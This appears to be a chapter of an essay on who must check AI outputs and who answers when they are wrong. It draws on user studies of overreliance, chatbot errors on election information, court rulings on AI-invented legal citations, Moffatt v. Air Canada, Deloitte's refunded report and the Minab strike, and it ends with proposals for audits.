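In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus goes through a similar list of methods people use to judge what they read online and argues that nearly all of them fail with chatbots. For example, a novice who can't follow a physicist's argument may still notice that the writer sounds like a physicist. That is reasonable evidence of expertise when the writer is a person, because people usually learn how physicists talk while learning physics. A language model learns that way of talking directly, so its fluency isn't evidence that the content is right.

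Agreement between chatbots' answers doesn't help users much either. Magnus thinks that someone who asks several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better off than someone who asks once. Goldman had earlier given a similar warning about people, that a guru's opinion gains no credibility from followers who repeat whatever the guru says.

Calibration, which is close to Goldman's fifth clue, means testing a source on things one already knows and then believing it about the rest. With a person, it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the questioner's did. Magnus tested ChatGPT on the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science. When he asked about the thesis with no lead-in, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When he first asked about a famous related argument, it described that argument quite well and then wrote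 several paragraphs about the thesis, which were often terrible.

That was a 2023 model, and current systems can look things up. Magnus's claim that a chatbot has no model of anything but discourse is also harder to defend now. But users still can't reliably calibrate their trust by testing a chatbot on facts they already know, because those facts tend to be common knowledge, where a chatbot is least likely to fail. A patient might confirm that it is right about aspirin and learn almost nothing about how it handles her antibiotic.

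Magnus does leave novices one useful method, rejecting the ridiculous. ChatGPT once attributed the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and a reader who knows no philosophy can see that two of those names don't match. The patient could catch a reply that called her antibiotic a heart drug, but she would miss a wrong reply that sounded sensible.

The list also leaves out tests that other people have run. If the hospital published how its chatbot performed on blind questions about antibiotics, the patient would have something like Goldman's third and fifth clues without gathering them herself.

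### Students who must correct their tutors

The duty to check looks least fair in education. In *Cut the bullshit*, Flenady and Sparrow (2025) object to proposals that universities treat AI systems as students' "tutors" and "collaborators" while holding the students responsible for the accuracy of the output. Students need tutors because they cannot yet tell good claims from bad ones in their subject, so a university that asks them to correct their tutor is asking for the skill the course should teach.

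Flenady and Sparrow connect this to a complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that written words reach people who can't interpret them, when the author isn't there to defend what he wrote. Universities deal with this problem by attaching authors' names to claims and training readers to assess them, but an AI tutor gives text with no author to readers who have little training.

Some educators make the more careful proposal that teachers should train students to judge AI outputs by the standards of their discipline. Flenady and Sparrow reply that students come to care about those standards because teachers hold them to account in person, which will stop if machines take over tutoring and marking. This objection depends on AI replacing teachers rather than working alongside them. Where AI does replace them, students would have the duty to check its outputs but fewer chances to learn how.

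The objection is right about claims that students can't assess, but they can assess many others. A first-year student can check whether a cited article exists, whether a quotation is on the page given, and whether the AI's account contradicts last week's lecture. Universities expected that much of students who used books. But a student can't reasonably guarantee that an unfamiliar interpretation of the evidence is sound. If the university supplied the AI tutor, it is in the same position as the hospital with its chatbot, and it has staff who could have tested the tutor first.

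### What a check is worth

Even people who are able to check can't check everything. Whether a particular check is worth making depends on three quantities: the chance *e* that the answer is wrong, the chance *c* that the check will catch the error if there is one, and the loss *L* that catching it would prevent. On average, the check saves

*e × c × L*

Suppose a system is wrong 2 per cent of the time and a check catches 80 per cent of its errors. If an uncaught error costs $5,000, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80. If the error costs $500, the check is worth only $8. Someone whose time is worth $40 an hour can justify spending up to two hours on the $80 check and 12 minutes on the $8 one.

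In the earlier example, the patient should clearly call the pharmacist. The chatbot is wrong about two drug pairs in a thousand, a heart problem is as bad for her as losing $50,000, and the call would settle the matter. Calling therefore saves her $100 on average and costs her $10. Asking the chatbot again takes almost no effort, but *c* may be close to zero if the chatbot tends to repeat its mistakes.

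Warnings about doubtful answers greatly change how much a check is worth. The earlier chatbot marked 50 of its thousand answers as doubtful, and 19 of its 20 errors were among them. With $500 at risk, a user who ignored the marks would value every check at $8, based on the overall error rate of 2 per cent. A user who looked at the marks would value a check at $152 for a marked answer and about 42 cents for an unmarked one.

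The calculation also shows why people check too little when someone else bears the loss. Suppose an accountant uses AI to prepare a client's tax return. An error would cost the client $5,000 but the accountant only $500, in apologies and lost business. Checking the return takes $30 worth of the accountant's time and saves the client $80 on average, but saves the accountant only $8. Unless the accountant is conscientious or is held responsible for the client's loss, the return will go unchecked.

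### What people do with AI answers

Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, most of whom said they verified AI outputs. The share was 91.5 per cent among those who had run into problems such as unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, and 80.8 per cent among the others. Both figures are self-reported and could be too high. The difference between them suggests that people whom the systems serve badly have to do more checking. Oyemike and colleagues point out that these users may also have fewer local sources to check against and pay more for the mobile data they need.

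In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati asked 56 people at an engineering university in Milan, most of them computer science students, to judge AI answers about the order of events in short videos. After each answer, the participants chose how they would use the system on a similar task. In 58.7 per cent of the 392 trials they chose to use it and verify its output independently, and in only 12 per cent they chose to leave the task to it entirely. Verification was the most common choice even when they gave the system the highest possible trust rating. However, they did not have to carry out the checks they said they would make, and they became more willing to delegate fully as the session went on.

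Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Checking a suggested answer takes one addition. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People with the chatbot opened it on about half the puzzles, and when it then gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right, while those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right where it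 was accurate and 31.5 per cent where it was faulty. Those with the chatbot were also more confident overall, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's harm, because many of these people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure. If the drop came only from puzzles on which people opened the chat, then in about 27 of every hundred such puzzles the faulty advice led them to a wrong answer when they would otherwise have been right. That is still a large effect, given that people could have caught the errors with a little arithmetic.

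Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing a sum to a calculator, which is a deliberate choice about one task, and from automation bias, an older term for the errors people make when they follow automated advice or fail to notice what it missed. The new term may claim too much, because the chatbot gave a short explanation with each answer. Someone who thought the explanation over and found it convincing would look the same in the data as someone who accepted the answer without thinking.

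In a third experiment with 450 people, according to the psychology news site PsyPost, half of the participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. With the bonus and feedback, the share of faulty advice that people rejected rose from 20 to 42 per cent. In the earlier calculation, a check was worth $80 if it caught 80 per cent of errors. It would be worth $42 if it caught 42 per cent, and $20 if it caught 20 per cent.

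Before people check anything, they have to notice that they don't know the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI interferes with this, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, those without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult it.

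In the third experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, so answering paid only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. They consulted the AI slightly less often than the others and did somewhat better, but with AI available they still declined to answer only 2 per cent of the time. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. When no money was at stake, the share of questions people declined fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

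Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that would defeat the model, so the results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary life. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has some reason to believe it about a film. But in the patient's case, as in the experiment, a confident reply removes the feeling of ignorance whether or not it is correct. Before she asked, she was aware that she didn't know whether the drugs were safe together, and that would have sent her to a pharmacist.

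Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from experience which AI assistants to doubt. Participants discussed a series of five hard questions with an assistant that had always argued for the right answer or with one that had always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant with the good record persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the one with the bad record 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the good one persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the bad one 48 per cent, which Jones and colleagues did not count as a real difference.

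The participants relied heavily on the assistants from the start and grew more careful only when they saw evidence of mistakes. This is a serious problem for the clue Goldman favours, because many users never find out which answers were wrong. A patient who takes two tablets on an assistant's advice and feels fine may have been given a correct answer, or may just have been lucky.

Warnings are a poor substitute for feedback. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites a study by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in data analyses that AI had coded, even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes. A patient who reads a warning at the foot of the page is in much the same position.

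Pochampally and colleagues' own study suggests that users are better at approving an agent's actions. In it, 20 computer science students used an AI agent for five everyday tasks, including finding a deadline in a folder and sending an email to a professor. The students wanted the agent to ask permission before it sent the email, with an average rating of 4.65 out of 5, and trusted it less on that task than on the others. They reacted less strongly when it checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, which mattered more but was easier to verify. This is a sensible way to divide their attention, and they were well qualified to approve the email because they knew what they wanted to say to the professor.

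### Checking a chatbot about an election

Voting rules are a fairer test of whether users can check AI answers than drug interactions, because election offices publish the rules and most voters can read them. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that researchers took their questions from popular Google searches. In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9 per cent were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a tenth of ChatGPT's answers on voting had such faults, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a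 third of Claude's.

Error rates also depend on what the testers count. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, September 2026) describes a study that found nearly a third of AI answers about voting incomplete or outdated. An answer that omits the need for identification may contain no false statements, but a voter who relies on it could be turned away from the polling station.

In a separate test of a harder task, the Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). The chatbots had similar trouble, with frequent errors across more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT, for example, listed a Senate race in Missouri that was not taking place. The chatbots often went wrong by citing inaccurate websites that appeared to have been made with AI's help. A careful voter who compared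 two chatbots might therefore miss an error because both relied on the same inaccurate page.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline can confirm it on the election office's website in a couple of minutes. With errors as common as these, it is reasonable to expect that of voters who know the site exists and can read it. Checking is harder for others, such as those who read only Spanish. In the nonprofit's test, only 15 per cent of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish, and 32 per cent of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

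Having every user check the same fact is also a wasteful way to catch a mistake. If a million voters each take two minutes to look up the same deadline, they use more than 33,000 hours to do what one employee of the chatbot's provider could have done in a morning. Even if the provider checked the deadline, voters would still have to check whatever depends on their own circumstances, such as whether they updated their registration after moving house.

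### What a duty to check can demand

Nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, so users have a duty to check only where they have some means of checking. The patient can tell the chatbot about her kidney disease, check that its reply is about the right antibiotic, and ring a pharmacist, since a call takes little effort and a mistake could harm her heart. If the pharmacy is shut and no one else can advise her, she can admit that she doesn't know and wait for advice if it is safe to delay the antibiotic. She has no duty to assess the pharmacology. Similarly, a student should open the sources an AI cites, but she can't vouch for an argument that her course has not yet taught her to judge.

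People who pass AI outputs on to others have a greater duty to check them. A lawyer who files a brief has the training to check it, and the client bears much of the loss if it is wrong, so the lawyer's convenience shouldn't determine how much checking is enough. Courts have applied this duty to lawyers who filed invented cases. But trained people also need time to check. A pharmacist who must sign off on 400 answers in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and a hospital that sets such a quota has decided for her that she will not check most of them.

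The hospital and the chatbot's provider should do the checks that would be the same for every user, since they can do them once and have the staff for it. They don't meet that duty by telling users to verify everything, especially now that experiments have shown that people seldom catch errors even when the check is easy. A more useful notice would include the pharmacist's number and a statement that nobody had tested the chatbot on the patient's antibiotic. Some patients will ignore even that, and the hospital has to plan for them too.

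## Who had to answer when unchecked AI output was wrong

Courts have decided who answers for unchecked AI output more often than anyone else, because lawyers have repeatedly filed it. An airline, a consulting firm and the US military have faced the same question. The people who could have checked the output, the people who had to answer for it and the people it harmed were often different.

### A colleague of 25 years

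Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents to show otherwise, but his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine, for cases supporting his side, then for more. It generated cases that did not exist.

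Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style but looked up none of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and believed Schwartz's work would be reliable.

Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find seven of the decisions. The judge could not find several either, and ordered LoDuca to produce them. Schwartz searched for one, *Varghese*, and did not tell the court that he couldn't find it. Instead of the decisions, LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and got the answer that it was. He knew of free websites where he could have typed in a citation and read the decision.

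In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that the rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role". Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. LoDuca therefore vouched for text he had not written when he signed the filing, and his confidence in Schwartz did not count as an inquiry.

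Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he could punish the lawyers only for bad faith, not for sloppy research. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by making no inquiry and by lying to get more time, and that Schwartz had done so by staying silent about *Varghese* and giving misleading accounts of what he had done. Castel added that the case would have looked quite different if they had owned up soon after Avianca raised the problem.

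He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. Avianca did not ask to be reimbursed for its legal costs, so it paid for the work of exposing the fakes.

### Why the lawyer can't pass the duty on

*Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment on two cases, is the English High Court's fullest statement of lawyers' duty to check AI research. Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty. Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, compared this to relying on a trainee's work, for which the supervising lawyer has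 always had to answer.

In one of the two cases, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank and its affiliate. He did legal research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor put it before the court without checking it. Of the 45 citations submitted, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge reading the papers. Al-Haroun apologised and tried to take all the blame, but Sharp did not accept this. She found it extraordinary that a lawyer should rely on a client for legal research, "rather than the other way around", and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

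This is stricter than ordinary conversation, in which the patient could refer her brother to the pharmacist when he challenged her. A solicitor may not refer a judge to the client, and neither solicitor nor client may refer the judge to a chatbot. The strictness makes sense because the judge has to rely on what lawyers submit, and a challenge passed down this chain would end at a tool that had made the case up.

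The other case concerned a homeless man who wanted a London council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his application. His trainee barrister cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI for her research, and the court never established that she had. Sharp reasoned that the barrister had either included the fakes deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and that either would be contempt of court. But Sharp decided against contempt proceedings, partly because the barrister was so junior and partly because of questions about the people who had trained and supervised her. The barrister said nobody had checked her written work, while her chambers disputed that she had lacked supervision. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each.

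The barrister argued that her legal points were sound and that the citations were like the wrong label on a tin with the right contents. Sharp replied that this missed the point. It was also partly untrue, since the barrister had told the court that the council had to provide housing during the review, when the statute only allowed it to. Sharp gave little weight to the suggestion that the barrister lacked access to textbooks and subscription databases, because the National Archives' website and the library of her Inn of Court would have been enough.

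Sharp treated the others involved according to what they knew and what authority they had. The law centre had never routinely checked barristers' citations. She referred its solicitor to his regulator and was particularly concerned that he did so little after the council's lawyer told him the cases did not exist. She found his paralegal blameless because the paralegal had passed on every query and followed instructions. So trusting a colleague was easier to excuse before anyone had raised a doubt.

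An error in Sharp's judgment also gives some support to her own rule. The judgment's appendix says that the judge in Mata's case fined each lawyer and the firm $5,000, but reading the order shows that they shared a single penalty.

### Two thousand cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from the legal technology company Vaquill, counted 2,184 decisions in the database as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. By its count, the American decisions that involved a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.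 The database includes only cases that somebody caught, so it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain fakes.

Courts expect less of people who have no lawyer. Charlotin's entries for 23 to 30 April 2026, as they stood in early May, include 25 people who represented themselves. None had been fined, and most had received a warning or an order to explain. Five of the 12 lawyers in the same entries had to pay amounts from $1,001 to $17,200.

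Paying for a specialist tool does not excuse a lawyer either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Three of the five lawyers who had to pay had used products from established legal publishers, according to Charlotin's entries.

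The heavier penalties of 2026 went far beyond Mata's $5,000:

- An attorney in Alabama had to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000 for the time they spent on AI fabrications. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) adds that the court recommended that the state bar find the attorney incompetent to practise.
- A federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief with invented material and false statements about his use of AI. Mullane (2026), in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney*, extended the suspension to the immigration courts.
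- A UK tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who had repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions, as Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, reported.
- Ohio's supreme court suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely in November. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had been dishonest about four invented cases, but she had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, so AI explains only part of the penalty.

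The lawyers in the Ohio and appeals court cases, like those in Mata's, had made things worse by lying. Judges seem to punish lawyers for answering a challenge dishonestly at least as severely as for failing to check.

Sometimes the person who should have caught an invented authority relied on it instead. Charlotin lists a Georgia murder case, *Payne v. State*, in which both a prosecutor and a trial judge relied on invented cases. The state's supreme court threw out the judge's order, sent the case back and imposed a six-month ban on appearing before it. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities. The parties may have to argue such a dispute again even if they did nothing wrong.

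### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives, and it replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page stating this policy.

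In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but did not explain why. In the decision, Rivers (2024) took this to mean in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. That phrase was Rivers's reading of the defence, though it has become famous as the airline's own. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

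The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to establish five things:

1. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. What it said was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It had been negligent in saying it.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had acted reasonably in believing it, although the correct rule was one click away. The airline could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

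Schwartz and Moffatt could both have found the truth in a few minutes, but only Schwartz had a duty to check, because he was submitting the cases to a court that would rely on them. Moffatt was relying on what an airline said about its own fares. In both disputes, the party that presented the false statement to someone else had to answer for it. Rivers could hold the airline responsible without finding anyone there who had written or read the chatbot's reply, because the airline had offered the chatbot to customers and had not taken reasonable care over what the chatbot told them.

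Air Canada had to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt had been without the money for about 15 months.

The ruling offers only limited guidance to companies and their customers, because small-claims decisions do not bind other courts and the airline presented its case badly. The airline mentioned terms in its contract with passengers but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. It also did not say what kind of chatbot it used, so the ruling does not address how hard it is to test a generative model that can answer the same question in many ways.

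### A report that was supposed to be the check

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check independently whether the system behind its compliance rules for people on welfare was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the report in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed errors in it and alerted the media. The department's *Documents released under FOI* show that a journalist sent it an academic's concerns in August. The report cited two works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, but Crawford had confirmed that neither existed. It also misstated the title of a real article by Terry Carney and, according to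 the academic, used it to support a recommendation even though the article argued against the kind of system under review.

Deloitte apologised at once and told the employment department that the problem was limited to badly transcribed references, but did not mention AI. In a letter to the Finance department, it said that staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code but not for these tasks, and Deloitte admitted that it had broken its own policy on telling clients.

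The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, on the grounds that payment depended on a report of professional quality. CFO Dive confirmed that the firm refunded more than A$97,000, about 22 per cent of the contract. Deloitte had to answer without any court involvement, because an academic had checked some footnotes and the department could demand its money back.

Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. That may be true, since the findings concerned a computer system and not the scholarly literature. But this resembles the trainee barrister's argument about the tin. A reader who can't examine the system has to judge the review partly by the sources it cites, and some of those did not exist. The department could have checked them before publishing the report, but it had hired Deloitte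 to avoid doing such work itself.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but the causes are much less certain.

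Most of what the public has heard about the findings of an unpublished Pentagon review comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in the review. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the reviewers found that AI was one of several causes, and that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Erfan's headline goes further than the article because it mentions only AI. The headline of a French account, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, also goes further than the reported findings by attributing the strike to Palantir's AI.

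The AI system was Maven, made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

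The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Until it does, outsiders cannot compare the press reports with the review or find out who approved the target and what that person looked at. Brian Hudson points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit or explain itself publicly after grave harm to civilians.

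If Petraeus and Amodei are right that a person decided, that person or a commander ought to answer for the decision. But a person could have decided without anyone checking the target. An officer who approved it using the same outdated images as Maven would have been very unlikely to notice a mistake. Checking it required newer images or another source of information about the building. Erfan writes that the Pentagon had gutted its civilian-protection office, which, if true, left fewer people to look for that information. Newsweek reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people shared that work, so we can't infer from the figure how long anyone spent on the school, but it suggests there was little time to reconsider a target.

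### Who could check, who answered and who paid

| Case | Who could have checked | Whose job it was | Who answered | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Lawyers, opponents and judges, often with a free search | The lawyers who filed them | Those lawyers, and sometimes their firms | Opponents, courts and clients, with some costs repaid |
| Air Canada | The airline; Moffatt, by following a link | The airline | The airline | Moffatt at first, then the airline |
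| Deloitte | Deloitte, the department or any reader with a library catalogue | Deloitte | Deloitte, to its client | The department, which got back about 22 per cent |
| Minab | People with current information about the site | Military staff | Nobody, in any findings published by late November 2026 | The people killed and their families |

In the first three kinds of case, those who had passed on the AI's output under their own name had to answer for it. None of the rulings described here made the company that built the AI pay. Those who answered could also have checked the output. LoDuca did not need to understand how ChatGPT works to discover that *Varghese* was missing from the law reports, and Deloitte's staff could have searched for Crawford's books. These cases therefore give little support to the worry that institutions will unjustly make people vouch for what they cannot check.

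The closest case to such an injustice arose in Delaware in November 2026. Three lawyers had put their names to a brief that cited invented authorities. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received it at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. The judge found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports. A judge can thus hold a lawyer responsible and still take into account how little chance they had to check.

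Outsiders found most of these errors, and they usually had a reason to look. Avianca's lawyers wanted to win, the council's solicitor was defending a claim, and Rudge knew the literature that Deloitte was citing. A patient who asks a chatbot about her tablets has no opponent looking for mistakes in the answer. If it is wrong, the first sign may be an arrhythmia, and her doctors may not connect it with the chatbot.

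It is also unusually easy to check whether a case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, and some AI outputs, such as a classifier's estimate that a patient will have a heart attack within ten years, cannot be looked up anywhere. Sharp could tell the barrister exactly where she should have looked, but a judge dealing with a doctor who had passed on that estimate would instead have to ask whether the doctor had good reason to rely on the classifier and whether anyone had tested it on similar patients.

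## Designing AI systems so that someone checks and someone answers

The lawyers who had to answer for invented citations could have looked the cases up. The patient with the two tablets may be worse placed. The hospital might have to answer for its chatbot's reply, but perhaps nobody checked it, and she is the one who gets hurt. The accounts of trust suggest five requirements for a better design:

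1. A named person or organisation answers for the output and has the time, skill and information to check it. If trust means passing challenges to someone, there has to be someone to take them. A pharmacist who must sign for 400 answers a day has her name on them but no means of checking them.
2. Users can see what someone has checked and what nobody has. If trust means leaving off checking, people can do it whether or not anyone else has taken over.
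3. Users can challenge an output, and a correction reaches everyone who received the same error. Otherwise a chatbot may apologise to one patient and mislead the next.
4. A record lets an outsider trace an error. Hardwig's chain of reasons is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, and an outsider can find that out only by following the links.
5. The loss falls on whoever could have prevented it. Trust itself never moves the loss, and an accountant who would lose little by an error has little reason to look for it.

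It is easy to meet the second requirement badly, by reporting that something was checked without saying what the check covered. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (Kadir, Liow and colleagues, 2026) traced six attempts to build teaching apps with an AI system at a workshop for educators. The system planned, wrote and checked each app in separate stages. Two drafts reached the pass mark for packaging and security, although another stage had recorded reservations about them and it was unclear whether they did what the participants had asked for. A teacher who saw only the pass could easily have taken it as approval of the whole app. Similarly, the patient would learn more from "A pharmacist checked this pair on 3 November for adults with healthy kidneys" than from "checked by our pharmacists", because the first would tell her whether the check covered her.

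### Auditors in place of users

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public cannot be expected to judge AI systems one by one. Most people encounter AI inside other products and decisions rather than choosing it, often without knowing, and have no practical way to refuse it. Knowles and Richards compare trust in AI with trust in institutions. Patients recognise a doctor by the white coat, and they can rely on it because the medical profession has rules and the power to enforce them.

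One proposal is for developers to document their AI systems for outside auditors, who would have the authority to stop harmful systems. The auditors' decisions would form something like case law, so later auditors could compare a new system with those already judged trustworthy or untrustworthy. Members of the public would need to know that someone with the right skills had the resources to examine a system and the power to act, but they would not need to trust any particular system themselves.

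Knowles and Richards suggest that explaining to the public how an AI system works could erode trust, because it implies that people must understand the system to be safe from it. This is convincing about a system's inner workings, since few computer users worry about the chips inside. But the patient needs an explanation of the claim, such as why these two drugs are safe together and for whom. Without that, she can't notice that the answer ignored her kidney disease. Knowles and Richards do think people should be able to challenge AI systems, including in court.

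In his 2023 essay *AI and Trust*, Schneier distinguishes trust in a friend's character from trust in strangers, which depends on laws and security technology. Diners don't know the cook, but they can rely on the health code that governs the kitchen. Schneier fears that people will treat chatbots as friends when they are services, and that companies will exploit the mistake. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid for the recommendation. He therefore wants the law to regulate the companies that control AI and to impose fiduciary duties on them, like those that oblige doctors and lawyers to act in their clients' interests.

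A fiduciary duty would cover conflicts of interest that an audit of accuracy could miss. If two antibiotics are equally safe with a patient's heart tablets, a chatbot could always recommend the one whose manufacturer pays the hospital without making a factual error. Schneier also complained that lawmakers were trying to regulate AI systems instead of the people behind them. This objection applies less to the EU's AI Act as it now stands, because the Act places duties on the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them.

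### Who checks the auditors

Auditors and regulators can be as hard to understand as the AI systems they inspect. Cardiff University's *Opacity and trust in institutions* describes institutions as opaque when outsiders cannot assess or understand them in the ways that matter. The idea came from how patients talk about healthcare systems such as Britain's National Health Service. A patient who can't tell whether a chatbot is reliable may also be unable to tell whether the hospital's audit department is. Auditors also make mistakes, as Deloitte did in its review for the Australian government.

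This need not lead to an endless series of auditors, because people can measure how well an audit works without being able to do it themselves. A hospital administrator could ask one pharmacist to write 50 wrong answers and slip them into the sample another pharmacist will review. If the reviewer finds 40 of them, the administrator knows that the review catches about 80 per cent of errors of that kind.

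Administrators can also estimate how many errors two auditors both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose two pharmacists review the same answers separately, the first finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *m* of the errors appear on both lists. The total number is roughly

*a × b / m*

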